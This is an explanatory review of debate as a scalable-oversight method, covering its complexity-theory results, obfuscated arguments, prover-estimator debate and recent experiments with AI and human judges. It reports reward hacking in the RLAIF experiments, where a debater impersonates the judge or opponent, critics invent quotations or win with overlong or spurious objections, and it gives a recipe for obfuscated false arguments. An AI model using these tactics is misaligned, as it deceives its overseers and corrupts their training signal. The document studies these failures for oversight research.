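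To generalize this, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. Without any help, H can answer only the questions in P, those that an efficient program can solve. If Alice may show it one piece of evidence, it can handle NP, the questions whose positive answers are quick to check. If Bob may then reply, Alice can win whenever

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

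where q is the question, x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to write every PSPACE problem as an alternating chain of this kind. Alice chooses the "there is" values and Bob chooses the "for every" values. Alice has a winning strategy if the whole chain is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

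The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes out a computation made of s logic gates, each combining two bits into one, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its two inputs and its output, which take about log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

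### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy. Their case for debate between real systems rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. They hope that where it is true, both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

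Training would also have to find that strategy. KataGo became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, but those games did not prepare it for the ring trick. Two copies of a debater could similarly share a blind spot, so that Bob makes the same mistake as Alice and doesn't challenge it.

In the paper's one experiment, two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only a few of them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. Debate needs some evidence that the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

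### An error that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions, with human judges, and presents remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adapt its answer.

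They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which at least one step is wrong, but neither side knows which.

Suppose x is the product of two enormous secret primes. Quick tests can show that x isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a million ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to do much of the work of factoring x, which he can't do if factoring is hard. If he picks a range at random, he will almost certainly pick one where Alice is right, and she will win.

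The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be an error somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct proof. Every step the judge checks is right if Alice is honest, and almost every step is right even if she isn't.

Barnes and Christiano concede that the factoring example is fairly easy to spot, since Bob might persuade the judge that factoring is so hard that his failure to find the error means little. But they saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments in their physics debates. They also give a recipe for making obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She uses this claim to support her answer without proving it, then does the same with more claims. With enough of them, some are almost certainly false,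 though she doesn't need to know which, and together they make the wrong answer easy to defend.

Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. Two of the honest physics arguments had about 30 claims each when they were less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search could find them if the argument is short, or if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. A false answer can therefore survive an equally able opponent, even one that knows it's false.

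### Writing the whole argument out

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write down every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require each step to be small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads the whole argument and names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If people always give the same judgement on the same question, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

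Under this rule, Alice can't use her argument about the million ranges. She would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are exponentially many.

The protocol also allows for variation in human judgements. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the literature. She leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this estimate, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

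Small errors in many such estimates could add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every judgement's probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kε. The number of human judgements then grows with K². In the published protocol, the judge draws 192(150K)² log 100 samples, which is about 20 million when K = 1. For a given K, this number is large but doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which is the theorem's concern. A more careful analysis could probably reduce it.

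A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. A programmer held to the same requirement would have to document all code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether a single system, with no opponent, could prove its answers to a judge with similar efficiency.

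### Putting prices on the parts of an argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice argue without writing everything out, but no longer ask Bob to find her mistake. A debate under their rules goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
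3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim in the same way, and they continue until a person can judge what is left.

In the last round, Alice gains a(X − p), where p is Bob's probability for the claim and X is 1 if the human judge finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. The value of a is +1 if she called p too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. This is a trader's gain from a single ticket at Bob's price. In the earlier rounds, she profits if Bob's price for a claim is inconsistent with his prices for its parts, much as a bookmaker profits from an incoherent agent.

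Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. For each subclaim, Bob sets a price of 90 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if the subclaim is true. He gives the claim that all ten are true a probability of zero. Whichever ticket Alice buys pays out nine times out of ten, so on average she only breaks even. Hiding the error no longer helps her, because Bob can admit that he doesn't know where it is.

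In general, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average, which is nearly the same as outcome indistinguishability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any fixed Alice, some Bob can do this with not much more computing power than hers, as long as she uses few subclaims at a time. His size grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of about a billion when q is ten. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which aren't available during training, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find him.

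Even if Alice is honest, Bob could assign her true claim a low probability and spread the error so thinly over the subclaims that each estimate looks almost right. To prevent this, the protocol requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being overturned is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε.

Suppose we conclude that most studies of a drug find that it works, because two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse this conclusion. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being reversed, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof wrong every time.

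If Alice's argument is stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim that comes up, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. Here d is the number of levels of splitting.

If the argument isn't stable, the protocol still protects the judge from false claims. For any strategy of Alice's, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η, so she can't raise this limit by lying. But she may lose with a true claim if she can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, could go to a computer proof checker instead.

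With ρ = 4 and d = 10, the honest reward is about a four-millionth of the value of the final ticket, so developers might need around a million debates to get a useful training signal. The theory is also recent. The main theorem of the 2025 version contained an error, which three of its authors fixed in 2026 by changing the definition of stability.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the relevant text. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton found weaker and more mixed benefits when the debaters had no such advantage. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence to the judge rather than from better checking of arguments.

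Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judges who could see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy of it could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows the difference in the judge's score between debate and consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

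| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

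Debate helped only the pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Being better at solving problems wasn't enough, since the last pair has a wider gap in solving ability than the first and debate didn't help it. The judge also had to check the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a gain, the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

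Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, since further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

A very large gap in skill is also a problem. Elasky and colleagues report that when Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap. But the success rate fell in every game as the stronger side improved.

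### Training against a judge

A debater that trains for thousands of rounds has much more opportunity to learn a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both Alice, who solved maths problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. A smaller model judged each answer eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

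When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating one or the other about 90% of the time. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without Bob, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The gain from adding Bob is small, but accuracy with Bob also stayed near its peak. This matters more in practice because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

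Bob had a word limit. Without one, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, Alice became more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

They then weakened the judge by making it answer in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first. Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy rose almost to what it had been with the stronger judge, though her replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

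Another test, by Kenton and colleagues, bears directly on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. They rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether or not Alice was right. In this setting, persuading the judge was harder for Bob than recognizing the truth. He made slow progress, although he could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when that was his only task.

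### Human judges and juries

People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known facts about science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

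Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate but fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

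In Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. GPT-5.2 already knew most of the answers, so we can learn little from its result about judges that don't know them.

Trained debaters can exploit any consistent bias in a judge, and making the debate zero-sum doesn't remove that bias. If the judge favours long texts, both sides do best by writing at length. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that AI judges without special preparation are easy to exploit through reinforcement learning, even on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

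A jury might help if its members have different biases. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes after a debate, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. It did not improve further when people discussed the debate and answered again. Among AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In these same-model panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time.

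### A safety case built on debate

In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case in which debate training helps produce an honest AI system. According to Elasky and colleagues, the sketch needs debate to supply a reward that developers can trust. It also relies on assumptions about whether training converges, explores enough strategies, and keeps obfuscated arguments under control.

The evidence for these assumptions is uneven. Kenton and colleagues' experiment supports the claim about rewards, but only for maths problems with a definite answer and a critic under a word limit. Prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscation in theory, but only for stable arguments, and its guarantees depend on training reaching an equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their protocol as a contribution to the theoretical side and write that the full sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". One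 of the gaps they mention is systematic error in human judgements, since their theorems treat those judgements as the truth.

Holland, Zhu and Xue argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that even honest debating would not rule out other harms, because a debater can often win with any of several true arguments and may choose among them to serve some other aim.
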